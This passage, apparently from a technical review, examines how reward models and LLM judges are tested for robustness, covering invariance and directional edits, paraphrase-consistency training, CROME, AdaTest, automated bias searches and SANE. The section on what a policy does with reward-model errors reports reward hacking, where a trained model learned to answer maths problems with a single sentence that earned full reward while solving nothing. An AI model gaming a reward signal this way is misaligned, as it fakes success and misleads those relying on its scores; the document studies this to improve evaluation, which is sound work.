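which gives f = 0.22 and a ≈ 0.94. On this reading, the model ranked most solutions correctly on their content, but the box decided about one item in five. In practice, the box more likely adds a bonus that matters only when the two rewards are otherwise close. The raw rewards fit this explanation, since across the models the swap lowered them for right solutions and raised them for wrong ones.

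This violation probably doesn't reflect a flaw in the test, because putting 90 in a box doesn't make it correct. But this model's drop was the largest of the ten. The other models ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 19, and QRM lost only 2 points because it started at 55%, close to guessing.

### Falls in confidence

A ranking test misses a lead that shrinks without disappearing. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, test for this with the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred response wins. If its lead shrinks from 2 points to 0.1, this probability falls from 88% to 52%. For each of N pairs, they subtract the probability after the edit from the probability before it. With mean d̄ and standard deviation s_d for these differences, they calculate

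t = d̄ / (s_d / √N) and e = d̄ / s_d.

Randomly flipping the signs of the differences shows how large t would be if the edit had no systematic effect. The method reports a weakness only if the resulting p-value is small and the effect size e exceeds a threshold the user sets. Because an audit covers ten kinds of edit, Zang and colleagues also limit the expected share of reported weaknesses that are false.

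The effect size, e, measures how consistent the falls in confidence are, not how large they are. If an edit lowers confidence by 2 percentage points on average with a standard deviation of 2, e is 1. If it lowers confidence by 20 points with a standard deviation of 40, e is 0.5. A report should therefore include the average fall as well. Some falls may be justified, because people may also find it harder to choose between two responses full of typos.

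### Sensitivity to damage

None of the edits in reWordBench should change the ranking, so they can't show directly whether a reward model scores a response lower when an edit makes it worse. Most tests that can show this come from maths, where many developers use process reward models, which score each step of a solution.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question, replaced it with one from another item, changed its numbers, or cut part of the solution. For a small Skywork model, removing the question changed rewards the least and changing its numbers generally changed them the most. They also measured how the edits affected accuracy when reward models chose the best of several solutions. The table gives average accuracy over four maths benchmarks, in percent. A 7-billion-parameter maths model wrote the solutions for the first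 column, and a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model wrote those for the second.

| What the reward model read | Skywork 7B, best of 16 | Llama 8B outcome model, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 67.4 | 35.2 |
| Solution without the question | 67.2 | 32.2 |
| Solution with another item's question | 64.7 | 24.0 |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.5 | 32.6 |

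The results support a weaker claim than Xu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models check whether a solution is consistent and don't really understand the problem. A solution that begins "Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back" reveals much of the question, so a competent grader could often score it without seeing the question, and an unchanged reward is not clearly a fault. Replacing the question with another item's is a better test, because every candidate is then wrong and a good reward model has no basis for choosing among them. In that test, selection by the Llama model was no better than no selection, which suggests that the model did use the question.

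In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) compared how harmless and damaging edits changed the rewards given by two process reward models. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and the table shows the average change.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the steps more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
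| Reorder the wording within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Replace the question with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Harmless edits barely changed the models' scores, but the models responded unevenly to damaging edits. It is unclear which model is worse at detecting an unrelated question, because the paper's text and averages are inconsistent. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalizes the mismatch and Qwen mostly misses it, but the averages fall more for Qwen.

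The large gap on false assumptions may reflect different criteria. In the published example, the inserted text adds an assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, and the calculation then continues unchanged. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, so its reward should fall sharply. The Skywork model estimates the chance that the solution succeeds, which an irrelevant assumption may not change. The small change in Skywork's reward is a flaw only if the reward is meant to measure whether every step is valid.

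Tiwari and colleagues' method of checking the edits adds to the doubt. GPT-4o checked every edit, but people reviewed only those that changed the reward by more than 0.5. They would have caught bad edits that produced large changes, but not bad edits that left the reward the same and so looked like misses by the reward model. The choice of cases for human review shouldn't depend on the score of the model under test.

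A small example in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) shows why tests that damage an answer also need a harmless edit for comparison. For a question about the capital of Italy, the answer "Rome" earned the highest reward. Adding an incorrect nickname, the City of Love, lowered the reward, as expected. But adding the correct nickname, the Eternal City, also lowered the reward somewhat, so part of the first drop came from saying more than necessary.

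Not all models are as steady under rephrasing as the maths models, either. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests vision-language models that decide whether a recorded attempt at a task succeeded. When the instruction switched between describing an action and describing its goal, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout each changed their verdict on more than half of the recordings. Models trained specifically to give rewards were much steadier.

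### What a policy does with the errors

Fixed edits test a reward model on a sample of changes, but policy training searches for whatever scores best. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) runs a similar search, using the reward model's gradients to rewrite text until the ranking flips, for up to 15 rounds. Success rates from such a search aren't comparable with violation rates for fixed edits, because the search only has to find one edit that works.

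Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult US maths competition, with only a process reward model's score as feedback. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model gave the rewards, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The study uses a solution's lowest step score as its Qwen reward, and a response without mathematics has no wrong step to lower that score.

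A simple directional test could have found this fault before training, by deleting everything after the opening sentence and checking whether the reward falls. None of the study's eight edits makes a similar cut.

To see what the other policy had learned, the researchers rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's solutions averaged 0.246, so training had raised the reward by 0.395, and the researchers attribute 0.169 of that gain, or 43%, to style. On ordinary solutions, rephrasing had lowered rewards by only 0.02, although that test used the larger Skywork model. An invariance relation that holds for ordinary text may therefore fail for text that training has fitted to the reward model.

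The 43% is uncertain because the study didn't report whether rephrasing also lowered the rewards for the untrained model's solutions. The evidence of a fault is that the reward rose despite the low accuracy. Low accuracy alone is weak evidence, since such a small model could hardly have solved many AIME problems whatever reward it was trained on.

### Pulling paraphrases together

To make a reward model steadier, Wu and colleagues added a penalty to its training. For a response y with human rating s and a paraphrase ỹ, the loss is

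(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

with α = 10 in the main experiments. They compared this with simply adding the paraphrase as another example with the same rating:

(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)².

Suppose the rating is 3. If the model scores the original 3.5 and the paraphrase 2.5, the first loss is 10.25 and the second is 0.5. If it scores both texts 2, the first loss is 1 and the second is 2. The first loss therefore penalizes a disagreement between the two texts far more than an error they share.

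The next table compares a standard model with the repaired one on the four parts of RewardBench. Accuracies are in percent, and drops are in percentage points.

| Items | Unedited: standard | Unedited: repaired | Edited: standard | Edited: repaired | Drop: standard | Drop: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 | 15.3 | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 | 16.6 | 8.7 |
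| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 | 20.7 | 15.8 |

On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences, the drop in accuracy from unedited to edited items shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points. More than half of that improvement came from the unedited items, where accuracy fell by 4.2 points, while accuracy on edited items rose by only 3.6. On Safety, the drop also shrank, even though the repaired model did worse on both edited and unedited items.

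Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on edited items is the better guide to quality, because a model can overfit to the original benchmark. This is reasonable for the leading models they tested but less convincing here. Both models in this comparison learned from a separate dataset of rated conversations, so the loss of 4.2 points is probably a real loss of quality.

The repaired model led to better outputs. The researchers had each reward model choose the best of 64 responses, either as the final output or as training data for a policy. An LLM judge preferred the repaired model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the figures were 58%, 57% and 52% in three settings, each with 100 to 250 pairs. Even with 250 pairs, the confidence interval for 52% includes 50%. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the paraphrases used for training, so it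 may have favored outputs that resembled its own style.

### CROME

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces CROME, a method that trains reward models to satisfy both kinds of relation. CROME has a language model list the qualities that should determine the reward, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and then generates two kinds of training pair.

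The first kind corresponds to a directional relation. A language model rewrites an answer to improve or damage one quality while changing as little else as possible, and the better version counts as preferred. If a rewrite of the kettle answer said to boil olive oil instead of vinegar and water, the original would be preferred.

The second kind corresponds to an invariance relation. It places two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Two answers about limescale are equally useless to someone who asked about the French Revolution, even if one is longer or better formatted. The developers don't have to list the irrelevant features in advance. With Δ as the difference between the two rewards, the loss for a tie is

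−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal (Δ = 0), and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. Pairs with a preferred response use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Before training, the method drops generated pairs that a baseline reward model already handles confidently and correctly.

With the open model Gemma-2-9B comparing answers in pairs, CROME averaged 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training. RRM, an earlier method that also adds comparisons designed to weaken shortcuts, averaged 82.5%. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning. Across six combinations of base model and training objective, CROME always had a higher average than RRM, but it scored lower than RRM on Chat Hard in three and on ordinary Chat in five.

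Srivastava and colleagues also rebuilt reWordBench from its description. In one comparison, CROME's accuracy fell from 85.2% on the unedited items to 67.9% on the edited ones, a drop of 17.3 points. RRM's fell from 82.5% to 64.7%, a drop of 17.9 points. CROME was more accurate on both sets, but the edits reduced its accuracy almost as much as RRM's.

When CROME and the ordinary reward model each selected the best of 32 responses, GPT-4 rated CROME's selection better in 45% of cases and the ordinary model's better in 22%, with ties in the rest.

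### How invariance training can cause insensitivity

A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a paraphrase penalty of zero. The rating term in the loss prevents this extreme, but when a paraphrase changes something that matters, the penalty can still push the model to give the two versions similar scores when they should differ.

Suppose a quality z, such as the precision of the figures in an answer, has mean 0 and variance V across responses, and the human rating equals z. The reward is wz, where w is the weight that the model gives to this quality. Paraphrasing accidentally shifts z by a random amount with mean 0 and variance v. The average loss is then

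(w − 1)²V + αw²v,

and the best weight is

w = V / (V + αv).

If v is a tenth of V and α is 10, the weight falls from 1 to one half. Qualities that paraphrasing preserves, such as politeness, keep their full weight. The model therefore learns to give less weight to precise figures than to politeness, only because the paraphraser reproduced figures inaccurately.

The lower accuracy on unedited items is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. Wu and colleagues tested only edits that should preserve the ranking. Testing the explanation would require comparing how often the standard and repaired models detect damaging edits.

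Srivastava and colleagues raise the same concern about labelling paraphrases as ties, because a rewrite can accidentally change the content. They also pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. This avoids rewriting, but the label can still be wrong. If one answer contains dangerous instructions, a careful reader would prefer the other, whatever the question was. CROME's higher safety scores suggest that these wrong labels did little harm in practice.

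In the CROME study, every version that added some kind of tie to the training data did better than the version trained only on improved and damaged answers. The study reports no version trained on ties alone, so it doesn't measure how much the improved and damaged answers protect against insensitivity.

### Training on the tests

A developer who found the format shortcut could add maths solutions with swapped formats to the training data. Accuracy on the swap test would probably recover, but the model might have learned only that boxes don't matter and could still favor an answer in bold type. The test originally sampled one of many possible shortcuts, but after this training, a pass mainly shows that the developer removed that one.

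Training on paraphrases gives some evidence of the difference, because Wu and colleagues report results for paraphrases separately from those for the 27 edits that the model did not train on.

| Items | Drop on paraphrases: standard | Drop on paraphrases: repaired | Drop on other edits: standard | Drop on other edits: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 1.4 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | 6.6 | 6.4 | 17.1 | 8.9 |
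| Safety | 11.8 | 3.9 | 9.1 | 5.8 |

On Chat, training removed 72% of the drop on paraphrases but 48% of the drop on other edits. On Safety, it removed 67% and 36%, respectively. A developer who measured only paraphrases would have overestimated the improvement in both cases. Still, the gains on other edits are evidence that the training generalized. Those gains may look slightly too favorable, because one of the other edits, translating a text into Spanish and back, also produces a kind of paraphrase.

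Chat Hard shows the reverse pattern, with almost no improvement on paraphrasing, the edit used in training. This may be because some paraphrases erase the subtle difference between the two responses. Training could not and should not restore the original ranking in those cases, so part of the remaining drop would be false alarms. Reading the pairs that still flip would show whether this is the reason.

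Testing on new items with the same kind of edit still isn't independent of training, because the model has learned about the edit and not just the items. A developer needs to keep whole kinds of edit out of both training and the choice between training runs, and preferably have a different language model write those edits. If someone trains ten models with different values of α and keeps the one with the smallest drop on reWordBench, that drop is no longer an unbiased estimate, even though no benchmark item entered the training data.

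## Generating tests for a particular evaluator

A fixed list of edits can only find the blind spots that its writers thought of. The Judge Reliability Harness, for example, tests how scorers handle changes in layout, wording and length, but it has no test for insults without swear words, which matter when testing a toxicity scorer. Newer methods have a language model propose tests for a particular evaluator. Each proposed test must then be checked for correctness.

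### Suggestions from a model, decisions by a person

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, divided the work between a language model and a person. Their tool, AdaTest, starts from a few tests on one topic, such as neutral statements that a sentiment model shouldn't call negative. It puts about seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3, which typically writes 25 to 150 similar tests. AdaTest runs these on the model under test and sorts them by how badly the model fails. The user reads only the top few and keeps the valid ones, which go into later prompts. The suggestions gradually move towards valid inputs that the model gets wrong.

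In one session, a commercial sentiment model correctly gave "This is not good" no chance of being positive. The user then accepted three more suggested sentences, and the model's confidence that the text was positive rose to 0.28, then 0.6, then 0.94 for the last sentence, "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

Ten people with a background in language processing found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. CheckList was a strong comparison, since Ribeiro and colleagues had found that practitioners who used it found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't. On some of the same topics, CheckList's templates had produced error rates of only 0% and 4% for the same commercial model.

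The person is needed because many suggestions are wrong. One suggested test required that "I'm tired of being silenced" not count as negative, although it plainly is. Sorting by failure makes this worse, because a test with the wrong expected result fails whenever the model being tested is right. The top of the list may therefore contain a higher share of bad tests than the full set of suggestions. A successor tool, described in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), lets the user answer "Not sure". This would be useful for testing judges, because the expected direction is often debatable.

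A model can still have bugs when testers struggle to find new ones. Ribeiro and Lundberg repaired a model that detects duplicate questions until new failures became hard to find. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) reports that a different tool then quickly found about five more kinds of bug in that model for each concept it examined.

### A planner with a catalogue

Hassell and colleagues have a language model choose the tests from a fixed catalogue. In their MT-Bench demonstration, the model read the judge's configuration and some sample items, then proposed nine invariance edits and five directional ones, with a reason for each. It included reordering the criteria but left out changes in length because the rubric rewarded depth. The developer can overrule these choices and add new edits, including ones that a language model suggests.

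A planner can prevent false alarms by dropping edits that don't suit the criterion, but it can also keep the wrong ones. In the demonstration, it kept edits that break a format requirement, which were valid tests only if the rubric covered formatting or instruction following. The main experiments used one plan per dataset, so they don't show whether a second planner would have chosen the same edits.

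### Searching for unknown biases

A search for unknown faults can start from the evaluator's own scores. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, examined Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. For each of 20 topics, they sampled responses from several language models and scored them with the reward model. Another language model read the responses and their scores, then proposed attributes that were more common in the high-scoring responses. The prompt didn't mention reward model biases, so that the language model wouldn't just list the well-known ones.

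To measure the effect of an attribute A, a language model rewrites responses into pairs that differ mainly in whether they have it. Write y₁ for the version with the attribute and y₀ for the version without. The two measures are

R(A) = average of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)

J(A) = share of pairs in which an LLM judge prefers y₁, with a tie counting as half.

The attribute counts as a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, that is, if the reward model favors it and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, doesn't. The search keeps the attributes that come closest to combining a high R with a low J, has a language model write variations of them, and measures R and J again. The table shows one series of these variations for questions about the assistant's political opinions.

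| Round | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces between words | 0.41 | 0.03 |

This line of attributes began with a chance typo in one sampled response. The first two attributes weren't biases, since the reward model disliked them too, but varying them led to one that was. The Judge Reliability Harness also has an edit that adds spaces, so a fixed set of edits could have found this fault. But the preference appeared only for some topics, and a test on other prompts would have missed it. Skywork-V2-8B's preference for lists also depended on topic. It gave them an average bonus of 2.30 points in answers to how-to questions, but only 0.02 over a broad mix of prompts.

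A search that picks the best of many candidates will pick some that only looked good by luck, so its picks need to be confirmed on fresh cases. Wang and colleagues first rechecked the surviving attributes on held-out prompts, using rewrites by models from three companies and correcting for the number of candidates. After a manual check, 17 attributes remained, from seven of the 20 topics. They then tested these on previously unused prompts, and 10 were significant for both the reward model and the judge.

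Some of the findings are clearly faults in the reward model. For example, when prompts asked about events that never happened, it scored responses with invented details 2.52 points higher on average, while the judge preferred them in only 16% of pairs. Other confirmed findings are less convincing. They include a suggestion to see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress, and a short checklist for reporting unethical behavior to the police or a platform. Many readers would welcome both. The fresh cases confirm that the reward model and the judge disagree, but not that the judge is right.

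*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for biases in LLM judges, starting from seven known ones. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse response in each RewardBench pair to appeal to one of these biases. When the judge picks the worse response, it has to explain its choice, and the teacher looks for new biases in the explanation. The rule for confirming a candidate is weaker, since it only requires that rewriting the worse responses in a second dataset, JudgeBench, raises the judge's error rate at all.

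The search confirmed 14 to 48 biases in each of seven small open models, and these raised error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. But even if rewriting had no effect, chance alone would raise the error rate nearly half the time. The average also overstates the effect, because it covers only candidates that the researchers kept for raising the error rate on the same data. The judge with 48 biases was already wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, which is close to guessing. The count also depends on the teacher. For Llama 3.1 8B, three teachers led to 29, 19 and 9 confirmed biases.

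Length may also explain much of the effect. On RewardBench, rewriting raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate was 27.9% when Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten responses to their original length. For a Mistral model, the three rates were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. Only 3.0 of Llama's 21.5 extra percentage points remained after cutting, and 1.4 of Mistral's 20.0, yet the researchers conclude from the remaining increase that length isn't the main cause. Cutting a response also removes whatever was at its end, possibly including the text that triggered the bias, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect comes from length.

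The team also built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, from ten of the biases. It contains only pairs that Qwen3-32B had judged wrongly with the responses in both orders. GPT-4o, an older model, chose the worse response in 74.7% of these pairs, but they were selected for being hard, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the biases mislead judges.

A search can also examine preference data without testing any model. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a tool that looks for surface features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 in favor of the preferred response. A reward model could learn this shortcut, but the odds ratio doesn't show that any model has, and in a safety benchmark a refusal is often the right answer.

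Retraining provides a different kind of evidence that suspected biases are real. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used 50 response pairs to identify six suspected biases of a reward model, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on data built from these suspected biases improved three reward models on two benchmarks of such faults and largely preserved their general ability. This suggests that the six biases as a group reflect real faults, though one or two could still be mistaken.

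### From a specification to a set of tests

The searches above start from how an evaluator behaves. Another approach starts from what it is supposed to do. In ordinary software, according to the survey by Zheng and colleagues, researchers already use LLMs to derive relations from requirements, documentation and source code. SANE, by Ludwick and Hsiao, does this for judges:

1. An agent (a language model working through stored instructions) reads the scorer's written specification, its implementation and output format, and representative examples.
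2. The agent lists the capabilities that the scorer needs. For a toxicity scorer, one is recognizing toxicity without profanity.
3. It works out how six general requirements, such as monotonicity, apply to each capability. From this it writes recipes, each with an edit and an expected score relation.
4. A panel of three GPT-5.2 votes decides whether each recipe fits the scorer's criterion.
5. For each recipe that fits, the agent writes test cases based on the examples, and the panel decides whether each of ten cases is valid.
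6. SANE keeps the recipe and its valid cases as a validated group if more than half of the cases are valid, which means at least six of ten.

The instructions and the six requirements are the same for every scorer, but the capabilities, edits and relations differ. The majority rule in the last step is imprecise because each recipe has only ten cases. A recipe that the agent carries out correctly 70% of the time has an 85% chance of passing, and one that it carries out correctly 50% of the time still has a 38% chance.

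### SANE and the fixed library

Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with the Judge Reliability Harness on scorers for faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Both tools used Claude Opus 5 and the same 1,200 examples from summarization datasets, and nobody edited the tests by hand. A group of cases shows a fault if at least one valid case breaks the relation, or if a relation defined over the whole group fails.

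| Count over the five scorers | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct suitable relations | 108 | 7 |
| Suitable pairings of a relation with a scorer | 108 | 25 |
| Validated groups (at least 6 of 10 cases valid) | 77 | 21 |
| Validated groups that show a fault | 31 | 10 |
| Groups with all 10 cases valid | 22 | 14 |
| Groups with all 10 cases valid that show a fault | 8 | 7 |

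The first row exaggerates the difference. The second row is a fairer comparison because the harness applies the same seven relations to several scorers, while SANE writes new ones for each. An agent can also raise its count by writing more relations. A fault appeared in 40% of SANE's groups, compared with 48% of the harness's.

SANE's advantage is clearer in the criteria it covers. It found faults in all five scorers, while the harness found none in the scorers for professionalism and toxicity. The harness probably missed faults in the professionalism scorer, whose scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings of politeness, though politeness is just one part of professionalism. The harness's fixed relations worked well where they applied. For coherence, three of its four groups showed a fault, compared with four of SANE's eleven.

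Each scorer ran only once per input, so chance could explain anything from a few of SANE's 31 faults to all of them. The harness's faults could also be due to chance. If 5% of cases broke the relation by chance, about 9 of SANE's 22 groups with ten valid cases and 6 of the harness's 14 would show a fault, close to the actual 8 and 7. If only 1% did, about 2 and 1 groups would show a fault by chance, and most of the faults would be real.

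If the rule required two violations per group, random variation at a chance rate of 1% would flag 0.4% of groups with ten valid cases instead of 10%. Ludwick and Hsiao's stricter rules instead raise the number of cases that must be valid. Under the strictest one, the gap in faults shrinks from 31 against 10 to 8 against 7, because the agent carries out SANE's tailored edits less reliably.

Of SANE's 31 groups with a fault, 23 had at least one case that failed the validity check, compared with 3 of the harness's 10. The remaining cases in those groups passed, but if GPT-5.2 sometimes approves a bad case, it probably does so most often for recipes that the agent keeps getting wrong.

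### Agreement with human labels

Ludwick and Hsiao also tested whether SANE's results agree with human labels. They used 11 language models in turn as the faithfulness judge, and measured each one's pass rate on the generated tests and its performance on FaithBench, a set of summaries that people had labelled for faithfulness. They measured FaithBench performance as the probability that the judge scores a random faithful summary higher than a random unfaithful one. The 11 models did not include Claude Opus 5, which had written the tests, or GPT-5.2.

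They then compared the two rankings of the models with Spearman's correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the harness. With 11 models, these values mean that a model's two ranks typically differed by a little under two places for SANE and by more than four for the harness. Random orderings would also differ by more than four.

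With only eleven models, the rough 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.5 to 0.96 for SANE and −0.5 to 0.7 for the harness. SANE's tests probably do rank judges better, but by an uncertain amount. The comparison used 777 FaithBench summaries, 165 SANE cases and only 55 harness cases. Each harness case changes a pass rate by 1.8 percentage points, and the harness's pass rates were close together, so a few cases could reorder the models. Repeating the comparison with 55 SANE cases would show how much the sample size matters.

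The harness's low correlation also doesn't make its tests invalid. Many of them are invariance tests, which measure whether a judge ignores layout and wording, while FaithBench measures whether it distinguishes faithful from unfaithful summaries. In the study by Hassell and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B was the least accurate judge on MT-Bench but also the steadiest, so a ranking by invariance tests alone would have put it first.

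The experiment covers only faithfulness, because both tools had suitable tests for it and a benchmark with human labels existed. Nobody has made this comparison for professionalism and toxicity, where only SANE found faults.

*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) makes a broader comparison of this kind, using text metrics instead of LLM judges. A language model rewrites human-written reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase to severe hallucination. A good metric should give lower scores as the damage increases, so the study calculates the correlation between each metric's scores and the damage level, which requires no human ratings. It also calculates how well each metric correlates with human ratings on ordinary outputs. The "meta-correlation" is the Spearman correlation between these two sets of results, and it measures how similarly the two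 methods rank the metrics.

For questions about regional facts, asked in Czech or Slovak, the meta-correlation was between 0.77 and 0.96, depending on the prompt and on which model wrote the damaged text. For translation from English to Czech, it stayed below 0.5. For summaries, it was 0.83 in one setting where Qwen 3 30B wrote the damaged text, but only 0.04 in one where Llama 3.3 70B did. This variation matters for SANE because its ranking experiment was on summaries and used tests written by a single model.

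The meta-correlation of 0.95 for Czech-to-Ukrainian translation is high partly because ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, failed on Ukrainian text. Its default version discards Cyrillic letters, so it did badly by both measures, which made the two rankings easier to match. Eigler and colleagues also entered several versions of each of their seven metrics, so the rankings contain groups of closely related entries. Similarly, a panel of judges with a few very weak models will be easier to rank than a panel of close competitors.

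Even perfect agreement between two rankings doesn't show that the individual faults are real. Suppose 20 tests in a set of 100 have a wrong relation, and every judge breaks the relation in all 20. The numbers below are invented.

| Invented judge | Failures on 80 valid tests | Failures on 20 bad tests | Pass rate | False alarms among violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 20 | 76% | 83% |
| B | 12 | 20 | 68% | 63% |
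| C | 20 | 20 | 60% | 50% |

The pass rates rank the judges correctly because the bad tests lower all three by the same amount, and a ranking depends only on the differences between judges. But five out of six faults reported for judge A, the best of the three, are false alarms, and a developer who retrained it to pass those tests would make it worse.

Human labels could help at that level too, if people read the generated cases and recorded which way each score should move. FaithBench's labels can't help there because they are for other summaries.
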